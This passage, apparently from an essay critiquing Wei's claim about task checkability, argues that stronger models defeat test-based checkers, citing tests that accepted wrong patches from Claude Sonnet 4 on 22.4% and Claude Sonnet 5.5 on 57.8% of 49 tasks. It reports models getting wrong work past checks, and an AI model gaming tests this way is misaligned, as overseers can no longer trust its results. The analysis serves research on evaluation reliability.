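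The most serious problem for the law is that a task's checkability can change. Wei recognises that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or thorough tests, but a stronger model can make that preparation less effective. A training checker has to reject every wrong solution the model might produce, which is harder than confirming that one honest solution works. On the same 49 tasks, the same tests accepted wrong patches from Claude Sonnet 4 on 22.4% of tasks and from Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. An audit that was good enough for one model may therefore need repeating for the next.
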